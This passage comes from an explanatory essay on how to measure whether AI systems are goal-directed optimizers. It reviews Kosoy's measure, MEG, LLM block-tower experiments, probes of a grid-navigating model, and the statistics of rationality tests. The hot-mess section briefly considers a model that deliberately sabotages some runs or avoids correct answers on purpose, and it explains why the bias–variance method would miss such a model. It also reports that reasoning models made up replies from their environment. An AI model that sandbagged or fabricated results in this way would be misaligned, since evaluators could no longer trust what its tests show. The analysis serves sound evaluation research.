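The weights make sense only if random policies are drawn from the right distribution. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork 100 times. A utility function that rewards this might take 10 bits to describe, and coin flips would match the robot with probability $2^{-100}$. The weight is then $2^{90}$, which makes a mere habit look like the determined pursuit of a goal. Kosoy therefore makes policies with shorter programs more likely. "Always turn left" then has a probability of about $2^{-10}$, and the weight falls to about 1. The weight is large only if the goal is much simpler than the policies that achieve it. For example, if the goal takes 20 bits to describe and the shortest policy that achieves it as well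 as the observed one takes 100 bits, the weight is roughly $2^{80}$.

This measure separates habits from goals better than a simple penalty on complicated utility functions. But a short program could try every plan and pick the best, so few goals would need a long program. In one version, Kosoy therefore also counts the time and memory a program uses. No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice one can only approximate the measure.

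### Agents and devices

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues treated the question as a choice between two explanations, which they compared with Bayes's rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior})}{P(\text{device} \mid \text{behavior})} = \frac{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{device})} \times \frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})}.$$

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a method that compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device". An agent is assumed to usually take the best action for some utility function but sometimes act at random, and simpler utility functions start with a higher probability.

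Suppose a mouse turns toward the cheese at 20 forks in a row. An agent that wants cheese and errs 5% of the time would do so with probability 0.36. A device that flips coins would do so about once in a million tries, so the behavior favors the agent by about 376,000 to 1. But a device that always turns toward the stronger smell would do so every time, and the ratio against that device is only 0.36. The conclusion depends on which devices the researcher considers and how probable they were before the test.

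### How well a goal predicts behavior

MacDermott and colleagues' own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how much better a goal predicts a system's behavior than a uniform random policy does. For a given utility function, they take every level of expected utility that the system could reach, from terrible to perfect. For each level they find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. The score uses whichever of these policies $\pi'$ best predicts the real policy $\pi$:

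$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; E_\pi\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision with $n_D$ options, and $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that the model policy gives to the action taken in that situation.

In their example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and runs toward it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log probability of −0.50. A uniform policy gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

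The score is an average log likelihood ratio, so we can convert it into a weight of evidence. Over 20 such choices, the first mouse's behavior typically favors the goal over uniform choice by $e^{20 \times 0.193}$, or about 47 to 1. For the second mouse, the ratio is about a million to 1. These figures slightly overstate the evidence for the goal, because the researcher picks the best-fitting competence level after seeing the behavior.

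Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the score unchanged, as it should. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs toward it, because its behavior is equally predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the first mouse's score if readers want to distinguish the two.

If the goal is unknown, the researcher can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class has to be limited, because if it includes a utility function that rewards exactly what the system did, any deterministic system gets the top score.

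### How much of its ability a model uses

A mouse with a poor sense of smell might want the cheese badly and still score low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate goal-directedness from ability. They define it as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by

$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{best}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

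$R$ is the model's result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting uniformly at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 0 means random performance, 1 means full use of ability, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability.

The models worked with three to five virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. They could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%.

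| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers, with a 20% chance that an action went wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting Wikipedia excerpt |
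| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights |

To estimate $R_{\text{best}}$, the researchers tested each ability separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran a simulation that added errors like these to the true heights and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

Subtracting the random result matters here. With three blocks, a tower of two picked at random averages 15 cm, which is 92% of the 16.25 cm that the best pair averages, so every model would look excellent on height alone. After subtracting 15 cm from both heights, a model that averages 16 cm when its abilities allow 16.2 cm scores 1/1.2, or 0.83.

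Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results cover only older, simpler models.

Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall a little short of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, though the results don't rule out a full score. Several models reached full goal-directedness on the cognitive-effort task. No model performed perfectly on plan and execute, but the top two scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly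 when that was the whole task but did no better than the others on the larger task, so their scores were lower.

The models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was one step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Longer conversations don't fully explain the drop, since the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

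The models ranked in a similar order across the four tasks. Their order was also roughly similar, with exceptions among the Gemini models, on a separate test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

But the method assumes that models try harder on the small tasks. A model that measures every block only once, in both small and large tasks, would appear to be bad at measuring but fully motivated, and would score about 1.

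The random baseline is also easy to beat. By a rough calculation, a rule that measures each block once and stacks the two that look tallest would get about 90% of the way from a random tower to the best possible one. A score of 0.9 on the first task could therefore come from a short fixed routine.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

Behavior alone can't show whether a model failed because it misjudged its surroundings or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move toward a goal square in fully visible grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

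All of the model's moves were optimal in grids without inner walls, compared with 67% in mazes with only one route. A uniform random walker would move optimally up to half the time in an open grid, where two directions often lead toward the goal, but only a quarter of the time in a single-route maze. On the scale that Everitt and colleagues use, with perfect play as the maximum, the maze result is about 0.55. Rotating or reflecting the grids, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference.

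The model was less reliable when a grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read the grid from the model's internal activity. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average. The researchers could then compare each move with the map the model seemed to have. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many of the errors may come from an inaccurate map.

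That figure also needs a random baseline, because some wrong moves would be optimal on the decoded map by chance. When the researchers accepted up to ten candidate positions for the model and the goal, even more of the moves counted as optimal. But random moves also pass more often when a move only has to suit one of the candidates.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to predict the model's next ten moves, and for these they do give a baseline, the $0.25^N$ chance of guessing $N$ moves at random. The best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But people and machines that move through grids tend to keep going straight. If the model repeated its last move 70% of the time, guessing the same direction five times would be right $0.25 \times 0.7^4$, or 6%, of the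 time. The five-move result is therefore much weaker evidence of a plan than the random-guessing baseline suggests.

It also isn't clear that the model uses the information the probes detect. The researchers changed its moves only when they altered its internal activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In 2026 Alexander Hägele and colleagues asked whether failing models are pursuing the wrong goal or behaving incoherently, like a "hot mess". They gave models the same questions many times and divided the errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). The inconsistent share grew as models reasoned for longer. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

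What such a method could detect becomes clearer with a simple version of the split. If a model picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, its expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2}_{\text{consistent}} + \underbrace{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}_{\text{inconsistent}}.$$

The table applies this to a question with four options.

| Behavior | Inconsistent share of the error |
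|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong answer | 0% |
| Picks one of the three wrong answers at random | 33% |
| Guesses uniformly | 50% |
| Is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks one particular wrong answer | 90% |

The method detects a wrong goal well when that goal leads to the same wrong answer every time. It would miss a model that deliberately sabotages one run in ten, always in the same way. That model's errors look more inconsistent than a random guesser's, because the inconsistent share of error rises as errors become rarer. A model that avoids the right answer on purpose but varies which wrong one it gives also looks partly incoherent. A model that always answers "A" out of habit has no inconsistent errors. The hot-mess results are therefore evidence against one kind of misdirected optimizer, the kind whose wrong goal produces the same wrong answer in almost every run.

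### Does the score depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they direct much of their criticism at MEG. If there is no cheese in the grid, every possible behavior scores zero for pursuing cheese, so a mouse's score of zero doesn't show that it has no interest in cheese. The equivalent in economics is a pair of budget lines that don't cross. In both cases, the remedy is to report that the test had no power.

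The problem is harder when two mice compete. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which is true. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures which treat the rest of the world as a fixed, random environment can't handle such cases.

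They also doubt that researchers can find goals by examining a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that systems can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognize it. That conclusion seems too broad for a test of one kind of classifier on raw weights. Arghal and colleagues did read the goal's location from a model's activity, though a model can represent where the exit is without trying to reach it.

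Rajcic and Søgaard consider the objection that these measures are useful despite their simplifying assumptions. They largely accept it, provided that researchers state the assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit. They also acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues' approach could handle some of their odd cases, such as a stone that "wants" cheese but can't move. They propose watching agents interact in realistic simulations, but concede that the ways people use AI may change too quickly for the simulations to stay relevant.

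### Who supplies the goal, and what counts as random

Economists' tests and these measures differ most in where the goal comes from.

| Measure | Source of the goal | Comparison behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GARP with Bronars's index | Any increasing utility function | Uniform choice from each budget line |
| Optimization power | Known or inferred preferences | A default distribution of outcomes |
| Kosoy's measure | Given, or inferred with simpler goals favored | Random policies, with simpler ones more likely |
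| Agents and devices | Inferred, with simpler goals favored | Devices without goals |
| MEG | Given, or the best fit in a class | Uniform choice of actions |
| Everitt and colleagues | Given in the prompt | Uniform choice among blocks or towers |

Naming the goal in advance makes the test much stricter. Any stable preferences can satisfy GARP, while the block tasks reward only tall towers. But a system may score low because it is pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score therefore doesn't show whether a model is pursuing brevity or has no goal at all.

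Some of the formulas are nearly the same as the economists'. Everitt and colleagues' score has the form of the normalized difference $(r-a)/(1-a)$, with the model's own best result in place of a perfect one. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* proposes a measure closer to Selten's plain subtraction. The measure checks whether a policy reaches the goal and subtracts a "triviality" term, which is larger if a uniform random policy reaches the goal easily.

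The economists have tried more kinds of random behavior, such as resampling real subjects' choices. The studies of language model agents still rely on uniform choice, which almost any trained system will beat. Researchers could instead compare a model in the block tasks with the routine that measures each block once, and a model in the grids with a walker that goes straight until it hits a wall. To beat the measuring routine, a model would have to remeasure blocks that seem almost equally tall, because that is where extra effort helps it build a taller tower.

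## What a pass or a failure should change in one's belief

To judge a test result, one has to know both how often random behavior would pass and how often a real optimizer would, since real optimizers make mistakes. These two rates determine how much a pass should raise one's confidence that a system is an optimizer and how much a failure should lower it, and the two amounts are often very different.

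### A 2% error rate against a coin

Suppose a system is either an optimizer or a coin flipper. The optimizer ranks all the options but has a 2% chance of answering each pairwise question wrongly, independently each time. The coin flipper answers every question at random. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes errors like the optimizer's as trembles, in which the chooser picks any option at random. A tremble rate of 4% gives a 2% error rate on pairs, because half the trembles land on the better option.

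With three options, the optimizer's answers form a cycle with probability 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96%, so it passes 98.0% of the time. The coin flipper passes 75% of the time. The likelihood ratios are

$$\text{pass: } \frac{0.980}{0.75} = 1.3, \qquad \text{failure: } \frac{0.0196}{0.25} = \frac{1}{12.8}.$$

A pass favors the optimizer by only 1.3 to 1, while a failure counts about 13 to 1 against it.

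With ten options, the optimizer answers all 45 questions correctly with probability $0.98^{45}$, or 40.3%. It also passes if its errors happen to produce a different ranking, for example by swapping two neighbors. A ranking that takes $k$ errors to reach has probability $f^k(1-f)^{45-k}$, where $f$ is the error rate. Adding these up over all the rankings of $n$ options gives

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-f)^{n(n-1)/2} \prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(1 + q + \dots + q^{\,j-1}\right), \qquad q = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

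For ten options this is 0.403 × 1.203, or 48.5%.

| Options | Optimizer passes | Coin flipper passes | A pass favors the optimizer by | A failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.0% | 75% | 1.3 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 11.7% | 7.6 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| 7 | 74.0% | 0.24% | 308 to 1 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 48.5% | 0.00001% | 4.7 million to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |

Adding questions makes random behavior less likely to pass, but it also gives the optimizer more chances to make a mistake. With 20 options and 190 pairs, this optimizer would fail 97% of the time, so a failure would be almost no evidence that a system is not such an optimizer.

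Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it, which can then be converted to a probability. Someone who is 10% confident beforehand that a system is the optimizer has odds of 1 to 9. With ten options, a pass changes the odds to 4.7 million to 9, a probability of 99.9998%, and a failure changes them to 0.52 to 9, or 5.4%. With three options, a pass raises the 10% only to 13%, and a failure lowers it to 0.9%.

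### When the rival is a simple rule

These figures assume that the system is either this optimizer or a coin flipper. If the alternative is instead a rule that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, a pass on ten options counts about 2 to 1 against the optimizer. The rule never slips, so it always passes, while the optimizer passes with probability 0.485, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.485/1.

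In practice one is unsure which rival to consider. Let $w$ be the probability that the system follows the rule, given that it isn't an optimizer, and let it flip coins otherwise. Then a pass on ten options has the ratio

$$\frac{0.485}{w + (1-w) \times 10^{-7}}.$$

If $w$ is 20%, the ratio drops from 4.7 million to 2.4, and a pass raises a 10% prior to only 21%. Even if $w$ is 1%, the ratio is just 48. Adding options to the test doesn't raise the ratio much, because the rule would pass a longer test too. A ratio in the millions is therefore justified only for someone almost certain that the system isn't following such a rule.

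The alphabet rule differs from rivals that can always be made to fit a result, because a researcher can write it down before the test and design questions on which it fails. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, quotes the statistician George Barnard's example of a rival that always fits, "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". Shah's utility function, which rewards exactly what a system did, also fits any result. Giving the options random new names for each question would turn the alphabet rule into a coin flipper, and a pass would again favor the optimizer over it by millions to one.

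A rival can also involve chance and still pass often. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) study choosers who have no preference relation and decide between gambles by random sampling. In one version, someone else may pick the order of the comparisons after seeing the first result. For three gambles with three outcomes each, that person can keep the chance of a cycle to at most 1/32. The chooser then passes at least 96.9% of the time, almost as often as the optimizer with 2% errors. They conclude that a low number of cycles doesn't prove that someone has stable preferences and makes occasional mistakes.

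The claim "it is an optimizer" therefore needs a test that random choice and plausible simple rules would both usually fail.

### When an optimizer fails

Failing a test is good evidence that a system is not an optimizer only if a slightly noisy optimizer would usually pass it. Strict tests with many questions are poorly suited to this, because a single mistake can be enough to fail them.

How much a failure should change one's belief also depends heavily on the assumed error rate. If the optimizer errs 5% of the time instead of 2%, it passes the ten-option test only 16% of the time. A failure then favors a coin flipper over the optimizer by just 1.2 to 1, while a pass still favors the optimizer by about 1.6 million to 1.

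Psychologists have argued for decades about what passing or failing a rationality test shows about a person. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that anyone who claims an individual's preferences are circular needs evidence beyond a reasonable doubt. The paper reconsiders data from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. It finds that the data from many studies designed to produce circular choices were consistent with choosers who switch among several rankings, each free of cycles.

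Such switching can produce cycles more often than coin flipping does. In the earlier mixture of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. If a chooser draws one of these rankings afresh for every question, its three answers form a cycle with probability $(2/3)^3 + (1/3)^3$, or one third, compared with a quarter for a coin flipper. If it draws a ranking once per session and keeps it, its answers within a session never form a cycle, although its choice rates averaged across sessions are the same.

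*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares the assumption of a fresh draw for every choice with a rival approach. A researcher who hasn't settled how the noise works can't say how often an optimizer would fail a rationality test.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* counts even actual coin flipping as fully rational, because a maximizer who is indifferent between all the options might choose that way. Failing a rationality test can therefore be evidence against an optimizer with strict preferences without being evidence against an indifferent one.

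### Severe tests

These two requirements are instances of a more general principle. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) propose that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning that the data agree with the claim and the test would very likely have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that the student has mastered the material if someone who hadn't would almost never score so well.

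Passing the ten-option test is strong evidence that a system isn't flipping coins, because a coin flipper would fail 99.99999% of the time. It is no evidence that the system isn't choosing alphabetically. Failing the test is weak evidence that the system isn't an optimizer with a 2% error rate, since such an optimizer would pass only 48.5% of the time. Failing the three-option test is much stronger evidence of this, because the same optimizer would pass 98% of the time.

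Severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is, and it needs no prior. Mayo warns against jumping from a statistical result to a scientific claim that the test didn't probe. It would be such a jump to reject the hypothesis that a model chooses by coin flip and conclude that the model has values.

### Allowing a few errors

A graded score can make both passes and failures informative. Suppose the ten-option test accepts any record that becomes a perfect ranking when at most three of the 45 answers are reversed. The optimizer makes three or fewer errors 98.8% of the time, so it passes at least that often. Each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings has 15,226 records within three reversals (1 + 45 + 990 + 14,190). Even if none of these overlapped, they would make up only 0.16% of all possible records, so the coin flipper passes at most 0.16% of the time.

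A pass on the relaxed test therefore favors the optimizer by more than 600 to 1, down from 4.7 million to 1 on the strict test. A failure counts against the optimizer by at least 80 to 1, up from 1.9 to 1. Relaxing the test leaves a pass as strong evidence and makes a failure much more informative.

Allowing errors can make a short test too easy to pass at random. In Ellis and Freeman's bracketing experiments, random choices pass one small test of narrow bracketing 9% of the time with no errors allowed, 26% with one and 41% with two. On their full test of narrow bracketing, allowing two errors raises the random pass rate from about 1 in 10 million to only 8 in a million.

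### Asking again

Repeating questions shows how noisy a chooser is. Asked the same question twice, the optimizer with a 2% error rate gives different answers 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%, of the time. A coin flipper gives different answers half the time, and a chooser that follows a fixed rule never does. The repetitions have to be independent, so running a model at temperature 0 on an identical prompt provides little evidence about how noisy it is.

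With enough repetitions, a test can also require positive evidence of a ranking. Most tests of noisy choice assume that a ranking exists and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that finding no such evidence does not show that there is a ranking, since there may be too little data. Toyoda's test starts from the assumption that there is no ranking and checks whether the data rule that out. Here, a ranking means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.

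A few repetitions are not enough to establish a model's ranking of two options if it chooses one only slightly more often than the other. If a model chooses the higher-ranked option in 60% of its answers on each of three pairs, establishing the ranking at the 5% level takes about 105 repetitions per pair by Toyoda's formula. At 70%, it takes about 26.

*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tests language models by comparing models of choice that require rankings with an unconstrained one that allows cycles. It uses Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios averaged over each model's possible settings. If the unconstrained model treats all choice rates as equally likely, then on three options the standard just described covers 75% of the possibilities, which matches the coin flipper's pass rate. Even perfect data can then favor that standard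 over the unconstrained model by no more than 1/0.75, or 1.33 to 1, however many times the choices are repeated.

Researchers can read the choice probabilities of some language models directly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) did so for five models, including GPT-5.2, Grok and DeepSeek. The models judged which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven kinds of violation, and each model got 12 sets, one in each order at each of six levels of severity.

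| Standard | Sets that pass (of 60) |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 60% |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 13% |
| A mixture of several rankings | 22% |

If the 21 probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, only 0.24% of sets would meet the weakest standard, so a 60% pass rate is very strong evidence against that kind of randomness. But the optimizer with 2% errors would meet all three standards every time, because it follows the ranking with 98% probability on every pair. Most sets therefore don't fit an optimizer with so little noise, though they could still fit one whose choices get noisier when two violations seem about equally bad.

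Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities before the models did any reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that think before answering. They also stress that a ranking is necessary for weighing moral values but doesn't show that a model weighs them.

### Predicting new choices

A ranking fitted to past choices should predict new ones. Suppose a researcher has recovered the optimizer's ranking and uses it to predict 20 further choices, counting 18 or more correct predictions as a pass. The optimizer passes 99.3% of the time and a coin flipper 0.02%. A pass therefore favors the optimizer by about 4,900 to 1, and a failure favors the coin flipper by about 140 to 1.

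The new questions have to compare pairs of items that the method hasn't already seen compared. Chawla and colleagues withheld every comparison of a given pair when they tested their predictions, so a method couldn't succeed by memorizing how often the model had chosen one item over the other. Shuffling the labels, as in the ladder study, shows how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the content of the options.

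For choices from budgets, Boccardi (2015), in *Performance Analysis of Axiomatic Models*, proposes finding the rational choices closest to a person's actual ones and using the gap to estimate the size of the errors. The next step is to predict what the person would choose from a new budget. The theory does well if the prediction is narrow. Large errors and undemanding budgets both widen the prediction, so its width captures both a poor fit and a weak test.

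A fixed rule can also pass this test unless it and an optimizer would choose differently on some of the new questions, as with the crate of apples.

### Picking the prompt after seeing the answers

Suppose a researcher gives a coin flipper the five-option test under ten different prompts or personas and reports only the best result. The chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.883^{10}$, or 71%, if the attempts are independent. The optimizer almost certainly passes at least once, so the likelihood ratio for a reported pass falls from 7.6 to 1.4.

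A skeptic can make the same mistake in reverse, because the optimizer with 2% errors fails at least one of the ten tests 70% of the time. Someone who tries ten prompts and picks one to report can therefore usually make a coin flipper look rational or an optimizer look irrational. Choosing the CCEI cutoff after seeing the scores has a similar effect.

Mayo calls such practices biasing selection effects, because they make a test more likely to pass a false claim. But in Mayo's view, searching through data can also make a test more severe. If a second model searches for budgets on which the first model's choices will contradict each other, and finds none, the pass is stronger evidence than one on randomly drawn budgets. If the search succeeds, the researcher should report how many budgets it took.

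Averaging over prompts can also create a pass. Suppose a model's choice rates depend on the order of the options:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each order gives a cycle, but the average gives the ranking A-B-C. Wasson and colleagues found something similar in real models. After they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models met both the weakest standard and mixture standard, with nearly the same ranking. None of those four average rankings matched any of that model's separate sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging over both orders is still a sensible way to remove position bias, but researchers should also report the results for each order.

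Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, helps readers notice selection. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that readers can spot changes that make a false claim more likely to pass by comparing the planned analysis with the reported one. It argues that this helps them judge severity in Mayo's sense but not in the philosopher Karl Popper's. Preregistration also can't fix a weak design, since a coin flipper passes a preregistered three-option test 75% of the time.

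### Disputed priors and rivals

All the probabilities in this section depend on a prior, and people disagree about what share of AI systems are optimizers. If the share is one in 20, a pass on the five-option test raises the probability that a system is an optimizer to just 28%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) explains more generally that how low a test's error rates must be depends on the prior, and that when most tested hypotheses are false, even a statistically significant result can be more likely wrong than right.

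Mayo and Spanos avoid priors by reporting only severity. But calculating severity requires the probability of the result if the claim is false, and "not an optimizer" covers coin flippers, rules that choose alphabetically and much else. *Error and Inference* (2011) raises this objection and asks why a Bayes factor wouldn't serve just as well. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) also notes that the theory of severe testing gives no general way to calculate this probability.

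Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, try to avoid choosing a particular rival. They consider every pattern of purchases that changes smoothly with prices and income and is at least a minimum distance from anything a utility maximizer would do. With enough randomly drawn budgets, any smooth pattern that fits the data must be close to the true one. So if the true pattern is far from utility maximization, no maximizer will fit the data, and the test will reject utility maximization.

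In simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, the test of plain utility maximization needed many observations to catch small departures 90% of the time, while the test of expected utility needed only a modest number. The guarantee requires knowing how fast purchases can change with prices, which they admit may be hard to determine. It also doesn't help with the shopper who divides the money between two envelopes, because that shopper's purchases exactly match a maximizer's and so are at distance zero.

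The objections are correct that no single number measures the evidence for "optimizer" against every alternative. A researcher can still report the likelihood ratio between "optimizer" and each named rival explanation, and readers can apply their own priors and add other rivals.

### What a study should report

A study that tests whether an AI system is an optimizer should report:

- the exact claim, and the rivals it is meant to exclude, including at least one simple rule
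- how often each rival would pass on the same questions, scored in the same way
- how often an optimizer with a stated error rate would pass, and how the researchers estimated that rate
- the likelihood ratios for a pass and for a failure, with any prior stated separately
- a graded score, with a cutoff chosen in advance
- results for each wording and order, as well as the average
- accuracy on new questions, including some on which an optimizer and the simple rule would choose differently
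- every prompt, persona, setting and cutoff the researchers tried
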